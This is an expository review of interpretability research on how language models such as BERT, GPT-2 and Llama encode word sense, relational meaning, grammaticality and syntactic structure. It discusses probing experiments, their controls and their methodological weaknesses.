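The structural probe recovers most of a tree from a small subspace. Coenen and colleagues looked for a similar subspace in which distances reflect word sense. They trained a matrix to make vectors for the same sense more similar and vectors for different senses less similar. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

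At first the matrix mostly pushed apart senses that were already well separated. Coenen and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding changes once the average similarities had moved by 0.1 from their starting values. They then repeated the centroid test on the projected vectors. As a control, they also ran it with random matrices of the same size. The table shows percent accuracy on BERT-base's last layer, where the original vectors scored 71.1.

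| Dimensions kept | Trained projection | Random projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The trained projection can be reduced to 128 dimensions, a sixth of the original number, without loss. Partly because of this result, Coenen and colleagues conjectured that syntax and word meaning occupy separate subspaces.

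But a random projection to 128 dimensions loses only about 1.5 points, because random projections roughly preserve distances. If a matrix has k rows of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k, it multiplies the squared length of any given vector by a factor with mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/k). The same holds for squared distances, because the difference between two vectors is a vector. The typical error is 12.5% with 128 rows and 35% with 16. The centroid test depends only on which centroid is nearest, so an error of 12.5% changes the answer only when two centroids are almost equally near. Even with 768 rows the typical error is 5%, which may be why the full-size random matrix also scored slightly below the original vectors.

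The trained projection's lead over the random one widens as the number of dimensions falls, which shows that some directions carry more information about word sense than others. At 32 dimensions, the trained projection scores 68.0, keeping about half of BERT's advantage over always choosing the most common sense (64.8), while the random projection keeps none of it.

Like the structural probe, the word-sense probe was not trained to exclude the other property, so the directions that best capture sense could also capture structure well. Word sense is only part of lexical semantics, and other researchers have trained a separate probe for the broader WordNet categories that words belong to.

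The trained projection helped more in the earlier layers than in the last one. The original scores may therefore rise steadily from layer to layer partly because distances between vectors show word sense more clearly, rather than because the layers contain more information about it.

### Interference from another sentence

If a word's vector depends on its context, adding the wrong context should move the vector towards the wrong sense. Coenen and colleagues tested this with 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. In one pair, a man "went to London" and another "went prone on his stomach". They compared the word's vector with the centroids of the right and wrong senses, first in the separate sentences and then after joining the sentences with "and". They counted an error when the vector was more similar to the wrong centroid. The similarity ratio is the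 vector's similarity to the right centroid divided by its similarity to the wrong one.

| Last-layer vectors | Errors, separate | Errors, joined | Average ratio, separate | Average ratio, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.43% | 8.23% | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| After the sense probe | 2.27% | 7.31% | 1.88 | 1.58 |

Errors are much rarer than in the main test because there are only two senses to choose between. The centroids also come from the same corpus as the sentences, so they probably include the vectors they are compared with.

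Coenen and colleagues conclude that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". Their control makes this less certain, because joining a random sentence left the ratio unchanged. Perhaps a word's vector moves mainly towards another use of the same word, or perhaps the random sentence also moved the vector, but in directions unrelated to either sense. The trained sense probe removed little of the interference. Joining the sentences added 5.8 percentage points of errors before the probe's projection and 5.0 after it, so most of the shift is along the directions that distinguish senses.

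In left-to-right models, the distance between a word's vectors in two contexts can be a poor guide to how differently the model treats the word. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared uses of words like "bank" and "mouse" in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The two vectors for a word differed most in the middle layers and became more similar again in the late ones, while the next-word predictions diverged most in the final layers. Swapping late vectors between contexts changed the predictions accordingly, so a small distance in late layers does not mean the model has lost the distinction between the two uses.

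However, some of their examples do not isolate word sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the words that show which sense is meant come after "bank", so they cannot affect its vector. Any distance between this vector and the one for "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must come from the different words before "bank" and its different position.

### Relations described in a text

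A sentence's meaning depends on how its words are arranged as well as on what each word means. "The pilot follows the teacher" and "The teacher follows the pilot" contain the same words in the same senses but describe different events. Similar sentence vectors are weak evidence of similar meaning, because the vectors may be similar only because the sentences share words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how information about individual words persists through a model's layers.

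Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, looked instead for the relations that a text describes. They adapted the polar probe, so that distance and direction now show the existence and type of relations in five invented settings:

- the order of variables by size ("x is greater than z")
- the positions of objects on a grid
- who follows or helps whom in a group of people
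- family trees
- stops on metro lines

Each text describes all the relations in random order and in varied wording. It may say that James is Joseph's dad or that Joseph is James's son, and it may use the active voice ("helps") or the passive ("is helped by"). The grammatical subject therefore doesn't reliably show who does what.

A list of all the names in a fixed order follows the description, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" The probe uses only the vectors from this list, so it can't rely on how close two names are in the description. Syntax is also an unlikely explanation for the results, because the names have the same grammatical roles in the list whatever their family relations. For each setting, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 30 networks of relations, each described in 20 ways, and tested it on 50 new networks.

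In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the scores peaked around layers 12 to 15. The correlation between predicted and true distances in the network was about 0.80, and the correlation for relation types was about 0.50 to 0.70, depending on the setting. Probes on an untrained model scored close to zero. The type scores for family trees were already fairly high in early layers, probably because first names indicate gender. About 32 dimensions were enough to achieve most of the performance.

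The polar probe for syntax did best at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison doesn't suggest that relational meaning and structure peak at very different depths. However, the semantic scores fell less in the late layers than syntax scores did in earlier studies.

Scores fell as the number of people or objects in a network grew. For metro maps and social relations, adding just two cut the type score by more than half. Scores may fall partly because the number of possible networks grows so quickly with size. Scores were also considerably lower for names that the probe had not seen in training, but they stayed well above the untrained baseline. New wordings for the relations had a smaller effect.

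Family trees and metro maps also do not fit the geometry exactly. If each type of relation has a fixed direction, a father's mother and a mother's father end up at the same point, because adding two steps gives the same result in either order.

### Correct answers and steering

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 uses this information by asking it questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" about 500 networks. When the probe made larger errors about relation types, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. The probe's errors about which relations exist were not correlated with that score. The first result suggests that the model uses the information about relation types, but a confusing description could also cause errors in both the probe and the model.

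Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore also changed the vectors directly. The probe learns a direction p for each type of relation, and the pseudoinverse B⁺ of its projection maps p back to a direction v = B⁺p in the model's own vector space. They added a multiple of v to the vector of the name that was the correct answer. In the middle layers, a positive multiple made the correct answer more likely and a negative one made it less likely.

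This is evidence that the model's answers depend on these directions. Adding and subtracting the directions had opposite effects, so the results are not what any disturbance would produce. But the experiment changed only the vector of the correct answer, so the direction might make a name more likely as an answer in general, without changing its relation to the other names. Adding the direction for a different relation would help distinguish these explanations.

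### The same code in different places

Polar probes work for both syntax and semantic relations, but this does not show that the two share a subspace, because each probe learns its own projection. Suppose a model stored grammatical links in the first two numbers of each vector and family relations in the next two. One polar probe would keep the first pair and the other would keep the second. In both pairs, distance would show whether a link exists and direction would show its type. The probes would give the same results if both kinds of relation used the same two numbers at different layers.

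The training objective also rewards this geometry in both cases. Untrained models score low, which shows that the information comes from training, but the two codes look alike partly because the same kind of probe was used on both.

Diego-Simón and colleagues directly compared the subspaces of the five settings with each other and with context-free word vectors, but not with a syntax subspace. For each setting, they took the directions of the relation types in Llama 3's vector space. They calculated an alignment score, which is 0 if two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies entirely within the space spanned by the other. The settings were largely separate, apart from a clear overlap between positions on a grid and the order of variables, which both involve placing things along an axis.

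Chance alone would produce low alignment in a space this large. Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and two random sets of four directions would have an average alignment of about 0.001. The overlap between space and order is therefore more informative than the lack of overlap elsewhere. The score also covers only the few directions for relation types, while the distances that show whether a relation exists may depend on many other directions. A low score between syntax and one of these settings would be equally weak evidence that the model had learned to represent them separately.

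## What happens when meaning and structure are set against each other?

In ordinary text, meaning and structure usually support the same analysis of a sentence. Word order makes "chef" the subject of "The chef chopped the onion", but a reader would guess the same if the words were shuffled. A probe that finds the subject of such a sentence may therefore be using structural information in the vectors, or only the meanings of the words. To tell the two apart, researchers use sentences in which the word meanings either don't indicate the right answer or suggest a wrong one.

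### Agreement in nonsensical sentences

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, even when other words come between them. In "Dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could pick the plural "bark" because it has identified "dogs" as the subject, or because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed the cue from meaning by turning real sentences into nonsense. They replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, and kept function words such as "the" and "for". "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find" after the preceding words. At least three words separated the two words that had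 to agree.

The models were LSTMs, the type of recurrent network inside ELMo, trained on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%. The first model uses only statistics of short word sequences.

| Model | Sentences | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of sequences up to five words | Original | 63.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
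| | Nonsensical | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words | Original | 81.8 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| | Nonsensical | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| LSTM with no such limit | Original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| | Nonsensical | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

The two versions of a sentence have the same structure, function words and grammatical endings, and differ only in their content words. The unrestricted LSTM stayed well above chance on the nonsensical versions, so it cannot have relied only on which nouns usually go with which verbs. The model built on familiar short sequences did little better than guessing, so those sequences don't explain the LSTM's success either.

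Accuracy still fell in every language, by 6.6 points in Italian and 13.9 in Hebrew. This doesn't necessarily mean that the LSTM represented structure poorly, since Italian speakers who took the same test dropped from 94.5% to 88.4%, almost as much as the model. Some of the nonsensical sentences are ambiguous, whereas in a normal sentence meaning would usually exclude one of the readings. In an Italian phrase that translates word for word as "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", the adjective should be singular and describe the orchard, but both the speakers and the model preferred the plural, which describes the rules.

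The English figures are less reliable because they come from only 41 original sentences and two constructions. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% on subject-verb agreement across an embedded clause, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% on agreement between two joined verbs. Gulordava and colleagues think the original joined-verb sentences were hard because of strings like "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be acceptable as a noun.

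These results concern how models use structure when they predict words, not how their vectors store it.

### Probes on invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argued that earlier probing studies had confused syntax with semantics by testing only on ordinary text. They tested probes on Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, in which invented words replace the content words. For example, "The chef chops the onions" might become "The blick drisps the glonds". To make these sentences, they took the test sentences of an English treebank and replaced content words wherever one of their 1,361 invented words had the right grammatical form, which left the correct trees unchanged.

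They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. The structural probe is trained to match all the tree distances in a sentence, while the variant that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had introduced a year earlier is trained only to predict the links correctly. The vectors came from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. If the probes relied on structure alone, the invented words should have made no difference.

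For the probe that targets links between words, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but all three still beat every baseline. BERT's vectors scored 20.4 points higher than context-free word vectors combined with each word's position.

The structural probe, scored by its correlation with the true distances, did worse. One baseline ignores the words and always predicts the links most common in sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a baseline that links each word to its neighbour.

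A high score on ordinary text therefore overstates how much structure these probes find independently of word meaning. The probes do seem to find some, however, because word meaning cannot explain BERT's remaining 20-point lead on words that have no meaning.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what the models encode, because the probes may be causing the lower scores. Suppose, for example, that the first number in a noun's vector shows whether the noun refers to a living thing, and the second shows, with some noise, whether it is a subject. In ordinary text living things are often subjects, so a probe trained on such text does best by adding some of the first number to the second. An invented word refers to nothing, so its first number only adds error to the sum. The probe's score would drop even if the second number were as accurate as before.

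A probe trained on invented words could not learn to rely on their meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore recommend training on Jabberwocky sentences as well as testing on them, but they had too few invented words to do this. If such a probe scored as well on Jabberwocky sentences as the original probe does on ordinary text, the vectors would contain the structure whatever the words mean, and the original probe would have used the wrong directions. If its score stayed low, the vectors of invented words would contain less structure that this kind of probe can extract. The model might need word meanings to work out the structure, or it might fail to recognise an unfamiliar string as a noun or a verb. Using random real words, as Gulordava and colleagues did, avoids the second problem but brings back some meaning.

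Even a near-perfect score on invented words would be limited evidence of grammatical knowledge, because the probes predict only which words are linked. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees (nⁿ⁻² for n words, by Cayley's formula), and some are much more common than others. If a probe also had to identify the root and label each link with one of 36 relation types, there would be 5 × 125 × 36⁴ possibilities, just over a billion. It would then be far less likely to guess the right one from the usual shape of English sentences.

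### Relations with varied heads

Even on ordinary text, as Vigneaux and colleagues found, the structural probe recovers fewer links when a relation's heads are more diverse. Their measure of diversity starts from the entropy of the head words, which is high when many words are about equally common, and lowers it when the words are alike:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links whose head is x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the vectors of x and y. If a relation has two equally common heads with a similarity of 0, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for each head, and H falls to about 0.15 bits.

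Vigneaux and colleagues studied 42 relations in BERT-base. After they adjusted for the average distance between the words and the spread of those distances, each extra bit was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the share of links recovered. The three factors together accounted for 74% of the variation. The estimated drop was almost the same whether the similarities came from a separate set of word vectors or from BERT's own. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

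Vigneaux and colleagues suggest a reason. BERT's attention heads pass information between words, and many of those that track grammatical relations pass it mainly from a relation's head word to its dependent. To do this for a varied relation, an attention head would have to respond to words whose vectors point in very different directions. The researchers have not tested this explanation, and the 42 relations differ in many ways besides diversity. But, like the Jabberwocky experiment, the result suggests that the probe's directions are not purely structural.

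### Grammatical or merely likely

Some researchers look for a simpler property than a syntax tree, which is whether a sentence is grammatical. But language models learn to predict likely text, and likelihood depends on meaning as well as grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake. A sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole may be grammatical but very unlikely. A direction in a model's representations that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences might therefore reflect only how probable they are.

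Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on 50,000 English sentences and on damaged copies made by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe used only the vector of a sentence's last token. They tested it on errors that linguists had collected or designed, such as "The cats licked itself", which are much subtler than the training damage.

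Researchers measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. On BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, this happened 71% to 79% of the time with the probe's scores in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It happened 58% to 61% of the time when the score was the probability the same models gave to each sentence, averaged over its tokens. The gap was smaller when each sentence was compared only with its own near-identical partner, at 80% to 88% for the probe and 75% to 80% for probability. This would be expected if probability mixes grammar with other factors, because a matched pair keeps most of those factors constant.

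Another comparison kept grammar constant and varied plausibility. "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" are both grammatical, but the first is more plausible. On pairs like this, the model's probabilities did better than the probe. If the probe had reproduced those probabilities, it should have done about as well as they did on both tests. The probe's scores and the probabilities were also only weakly to moderately correlated, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark.

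The vectors also encode likelihood. When Wang and colleagues trained a second probe to predict a sentence's probability from the last token's vector, it explained 51% to 68% of the variation. The same vector therefore holds both properties, and different weighted sums extract them. The first probe may not measure grammar alone, however, because the word deletions and insertions in its training data also damage a sentence's meaning.

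In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a simpler probe and more controls. They computed the centroids of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences' vectors, then took the direction from the ungrammatical centroid to the grammatical one. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its vector, measured from the average, points more towards the grammatical side. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

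Directions based on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook worked on 13% of the BLiMP contrasts in the smallest model and 94% in the best one, Qwen3-14B. To count as working, a direction had to beat one computed from shuffled labels by only five percentage points. In five of the strongest models, accuracy on English averaged about 67%. However, the signal was present at the word that made a sentence ungrammatical and absent at the word before.

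To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim computed the direction from unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. If the direction mainly reflected probability, it should have pointed the wrong way. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. To separate grammaticality from plausibility, they computed the direction from plausible sentences and tested it on grammatical and ungrammatical implausible ones. This is close to Chomsky's contrast between "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and a scrambled version of it. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points.

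The direction was not purely grammatical. Tested on sentences that differ in plausibility, truth or how easily one can picture them, directions for grammaticality beat the shuffled labels in 11% of cases, compared with 56% when both training and test concerned grammar. Li and Kim therefore removed the shared part. If θ is the grammaticality direction and φ is a direction for one of the other properties, the corrected direction is

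θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

which is orthogonal to φ. The corrected directions classified sentences about as well as the originals. When φ was instead the average of other grammaticality directions, accuracy fell to about chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal that is there.

Most of the grammaticality signal therefore lies along a different direction from plausibility and the other properties tested. But the correction removes only one direction at a time, either the average for all these properties or the one most similar to θ, so information about meaning along other directions could still contribute to the signal.

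Tests in other languages limit how much particular words can contribute to the results, because the words mostly change while some of the grammar stays similar. In the Llama models, directions computed from English worked almost as often on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese as directions computed from each of those languages. The English directions worked much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues' English-trained probe did better than probability in most of its tests on six other languages.

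Li and Kim have not yet connected this direction with the trees that structural probes recover. Such a direction could mark a sentence as ungrammatical without showing which words belong together. They plan to repeat their tests with Jabberwocky sentences.

### Swapped subjects and objects

One weakness of both invented words and random combinations is that little in a model's training data resembles them. An alternative is to put real words in unexpected roles. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained a small neural network for each layer of BERT-base and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects, using 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from ordinary sentences.

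Papadimitriou and colleagues then divided the test nouns into typical and untypical cases. A noun was typical if a probe on its context-free vector predicted the right role, as it might for "chef" as a subject, and untypical if that prediction was wrong. For typical nouns, the probes did well at every layer. For untypical nouns, they mostly predicted the wrong role in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. The low early scores result partly from this selection, so the later rise in accuracy is the informative result. An average over all nouns would have hidden that rise, because most nouns in ordinary text are typical.

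The other words in the sentence could have caused the rise, regardless of their order. "Onion" is more likely to be the subject in a sentence that also contains "made" and "cry". The next test ruled this out by swapping the subject and object without changing any words, as in "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes were highly accurate on both versions, classifying the same noun as a subject or an object depending on its position. Both versions contain the same words, so BERT's vectors must reflect word order.

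A crude rule, such as treating the earlier noun as the subject, would also give this result. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving each word at most two places so that it kept its approximate position. The probes did little better than chance on untypical nouns, so approximate position is not enough to explain the result. But the shuffled sentences were again unlike normal text, which may also have lowered the scores.

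The results for GPT-2 were similar. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has not yet reached the verb when it computes the vector for "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef". The information that marks "onion" as the subject must therefore come from the noun itself and the words before it, and the noun alone suggests a grammatical object.

The experiment mainly provides evidence about how the vectors differ between layers. Early vectors mostly reflect the role a noun usually has, and later ones the role it has in the sentence. But the later information may not be purely structural. The subject of these sentences typically also does the action, so a vector that encodes "the one who chops" would pass the test as easily as one that encodes "subject". A passive sentence would distinguish these possibilities, because in "The onion was chopped by the chef", the onion is the subject but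 the chef does the chopping.

### Same wording, different meaning

Whole sentences can also have similar vectors merely because they share words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tests this with groups of three sentences, in which shared wording competes with shared meaning. An invented example would be:

- **Anchor:** "A black dog lies on a white rug"
- **Paraphrase:** "There is a dark hound stretched out on a pale carpet"
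- **Distractor:** "A white dog lies on a black rug"

A model passes if the vectors of the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If all the distances were random, it would pass a third of the time.

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, failures occurred at every depth, though they were less common in the later layers, especially in the versions trained to follow instructions. The paper also tested two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. These models passed almost every test when the distractor named a different person, place or thing, but did poorly when it changed only a property such as colour, or the relation between two things.

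Failures on the triplets were most frequent in the middle layers, where words were also hardest to identify from their vectors. The paper measured this with a linear probe, whose accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network and rose somewhat after that. Scores on several standard tests of sentence meaning were also flat or falling in the middle layers. Information about meaning therefore does not simply replace information about words as depth increases, since for a while both are harder to read from the vectors.

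The same weakness affects tools that rely on vectors. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing its contextual vectors with those of a reference text. When the researchers added a text that borrowed wording without summarising the document, BERTScore rated it at least as highly as the correct summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

Wording had a smaller effect on predictions. After the researchers edited a single fact in a model, its top answer changed for 57% of unrelated prompts worded similarly to the edited fact and 49% of prompts worded differently.

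The triplets do not show whether shared words or shared structure caused the failures. In the example, the distractor has the same sequence of parts of speech as the anchor, while the paraphrase changes both the words and the structure. Separating these influences requires sentences that share structure but not words, like those of Acevedo and colleagues.

### Answering from the template

Structure can also mislead a model when it answers a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense. They call such a sequence a syntactic template and suspect that models learn to associate templates with topics.

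The word "Paris" alone might have prompted the answer, so they ran a controlled experiment. They further trained three OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 simple facts, using one template for each kind of fact. The sentences were vague, such as one stating that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country, so that the wording would not reveal the topic. They then asked for each fact with its training template and with a template that belonged to another kind of fact. They also changed the words within each template, or paraphrased the sentence, which changes the template but keeps the meaning. The table shows the proportion of correct answers.

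| Model | Template | Original words | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Same topic | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| | Other topic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | Same topic | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| | Other topic | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | Same topic | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| | Other topic | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

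Both rows for each model use the same names and correct answers, but the wrong template cut accuracy by about half. The models had therefore not simply memorised which names go together. The synonym results show that they were not relying on the exact words either. Accuracy was just as high with antonyms in the familiar template, although antonyms change what the sentence means, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override semantics.

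The results for random words weaken this conclusion. These sentences also keep the template, but accuracy fell to between 0.13 and 0.24. A familiar sequence of parts of speech was therefore not enough to keep accuracy high, and the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of how these models behaved. Unlike random words, antonyms tend to occur in the same contexts as the words they replace, so a model may give an antonym and the original word similar vectors. The models may have responded to a combination of the template and roughly familiar words.

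Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. In sentiment classification of short messages, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 in templates they counted as familiar to 0.48 in the others. GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36, but they call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on the data the templates came from. On a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.84 to 0.81.

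The way they sorted the templates is another reason for caution. They counted a template as familiar for a given question if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A template that leads a model to a wrong answer will probably do so again after a few words have changed, so some drop would appear even if the model had never associated templates with topics. The controlled experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned each template to a kind of fact in advance. It shows that models can come to depend on a sentence's form when its meaning should decide the answer, but only after training in which form and topic always went together.

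## Do meaning and structure lie in different directions of the same space?

A structural probe finds grammatical links from the distances between word vectors, and the centroid test also uses distances to find word senses. Coenen and colleagues saw an apparent contradiction in this, since a vector has only one position. They conjectured that BERT holds syntax and word meaning "in separate complementary subspaces", that is, along different directions of the same space. A word's position in one subspace would then depend on the syntax tree, and its position in the other on the word's sense.

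The small size of the word-sense subspace was part of the evidence that meaning and structure lie in different directions. But two small subspaces can overlap or even coincide, so Coenen and colleagues also compared the directions.

### The singular-value test

They took the matrix A of their word-sense probe and the matrix B of a structural probe. Each row of either matrix is a direction in BERT's vector space, and its dot product with a word's vector gives one of the probe's output numbers. The product ABᵀ contains the dot product of every row of A with every row of B. If every row of A were perpendicular to every row of B, all the entries would be 0.

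A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. If a matrix maps vectors in most directions to nearly zero, only a few of its singular values are well above zero. Coenen and colleagues sorted the singular values from largest to smallest and found that those of the product fell to zero faster than those of A or B alone. They took this as a sign that the two probes are orthogonal.

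However, the singular values of the product can fall faster than those of either probe even when both probes use the same directions. Suppose A and B were the same matrix, with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The singular values of AAᵀ would be the squares, 1, 0.25 and 0.01, which fall faster. A useful baseline would be the same product after randomly rotating one of the matrices. Coenen and colleagues give no random baseline, and they do not state which layer the probes came from.

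They report the same pattern for the other possible product, AᵀB, but AᵀB does not compare directions in BERT's space. Rotating a probe's output leaves all its distances unchanged, so B and UB are equivalent probes for any rotation U. Replacing B with UB does not affect the singular values of ABᵀ, but it can change those of AᵀB, which therefore depend on which of the equivalent probes training happens to find. If the matrices store directions as columns, the two products swap roles. Since the singular values decline fast in both products, the decline seems to mostly reflect the one already present in A and B.

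### One rotation for several tasks

Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček designed a more direct comparison in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. Separately trained probes are hard to compare because each has its own axes, so Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for several tasks on one shared set of axes.

Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, which means a rotation Vᵀ, a scaling of each coordinate by D and another rotation U. The last rotation does not affect lengths and drops out of the distance formula. The predicted distance between two words becomes

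‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where d is a list of scaling factors, one per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With a single task, this is equivalent to an ordinary structural probe. In joint training, all the tasks share the rotation, and each has its own scaling vector. A task uses a dimension if its factor there is not practically zero. In the rotated version of the bank example, Vᵀ would turn the vectors back by 45 degrees. The scaling vector would then be (1, 0) for sense and (0, 1) for role, with no dimension in common.

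Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the probes on every layer of BERT-large, using English web text. They predicted distances and depths in four structures:

- the dependency tree of the sentence
- the WordNet tree of categories, in which "oak" is below "tree"
- the order of the words in the sentence
- randomly generated trees, as a control for memorization

The WordNet task covers only distances between two nouns or two verbs. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each word by its dictionary form and part of speech, so "bank" apparently has the same place in the tree whether it means a river bank or a money bank. The task therefore tests a word's broader category, and probably not its sense in a particular sentence.

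At the best layers, sharing a rotation lowered the correlation with the true distances only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.832 for dependency trees and from 0.803 to 0.792 for WordNet. Scaling BERT's original coordinates without rotation gave correlations of only 0.513 and 0.560, which confirms that neither property is aligned with individual coordinates. For random trees, the correlation was only about 0.2 even on the training sentences.

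Most scaling factors shrank to nearly zero during training, and dropping their dimensions left the scores practically unchanged. At layer 16, dependency distance used 126 dimensions and WordNet distance used 131, with none in common. The smaller sets for depth, 62 dimensions for dependency trees and 20 for WordNet, had none in common either.

### The overlap expected by chance

Two random sets of a and b dimensions from BERT-large's 1,024 would share ab/1,024 dimensions on average. For dependency trees and WordNet, this is 126 × 131 / 1,024, or about 16. The table compares the observed and expected overlaps for the distance tasks at layer 16.

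| Tasks | Dimensions used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree and WordNet | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16.1 |
| Dependency tree and word position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 8.6 |
| WordNet and word position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9.0 |
| Dependency tree and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32.2 |
| WordNet and random trees | 131 and 262 | 19 | 33.5 |
| Word position and random trees | 70 and 262 | 50 | 17.9 |

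Random picks would produce zero overlap between dependency trees and WordNet only about once in 100 million tries. For two random subspaces of these sizes, the squared cosines between all their axes also add up to 16.1 on average. The result is therefore stronger than the near-orthogonality expected of random subspaces.

The method can also find overlaps. Dependency trees and word position share 23 dimensions, almost three times the expected number. Limisiewicz and Mareček say this is because relative position often reveals which words are linked.

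But WordNet also shares unusually few dimensions with the random trees: 19 instead of about 34 for distance, and 5 instead of about 17 for word depth. There is no linguistic reason for word categories to lie outside the dimensions that help a probe memorize random trees. Some of the separation between WordNet and syntax may therefore come from the design of the WordNet task, perhaps its restriction to nouns and verbs. A control with random trees over only nouns and verbs would show how much of the separation comes from that restriction.

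The separation also depends on the layer. The sets for syntax and WordNet were disjoint at layer 6, the best layer for WordNet, and at layer 16, the best for syntax. They were less clearly separate in the first layer, and the separation almost disappeared in the top one. The orthogonal probe therefore supports the original conjecture mainly for middle layers, whereas Coenen and colleagues' main results on word senses come from the last layer of BERT-base, though the models and the tests of meaning also differ.

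### Separate dimensions, related information

With a shared rotation, two axes can only be identical or perpendicular. If the best directions for meaning and structure were 45 degrees apart, the probe could not place one axis along each. The small loss from joint training shows that a perpendicular arrangement fits almost as well as separate probes do, but other arrangements may fit equally well. Limisiewicz and Mareček note that their training objective is not convex, so training can end in different solutions depending on where it starts.

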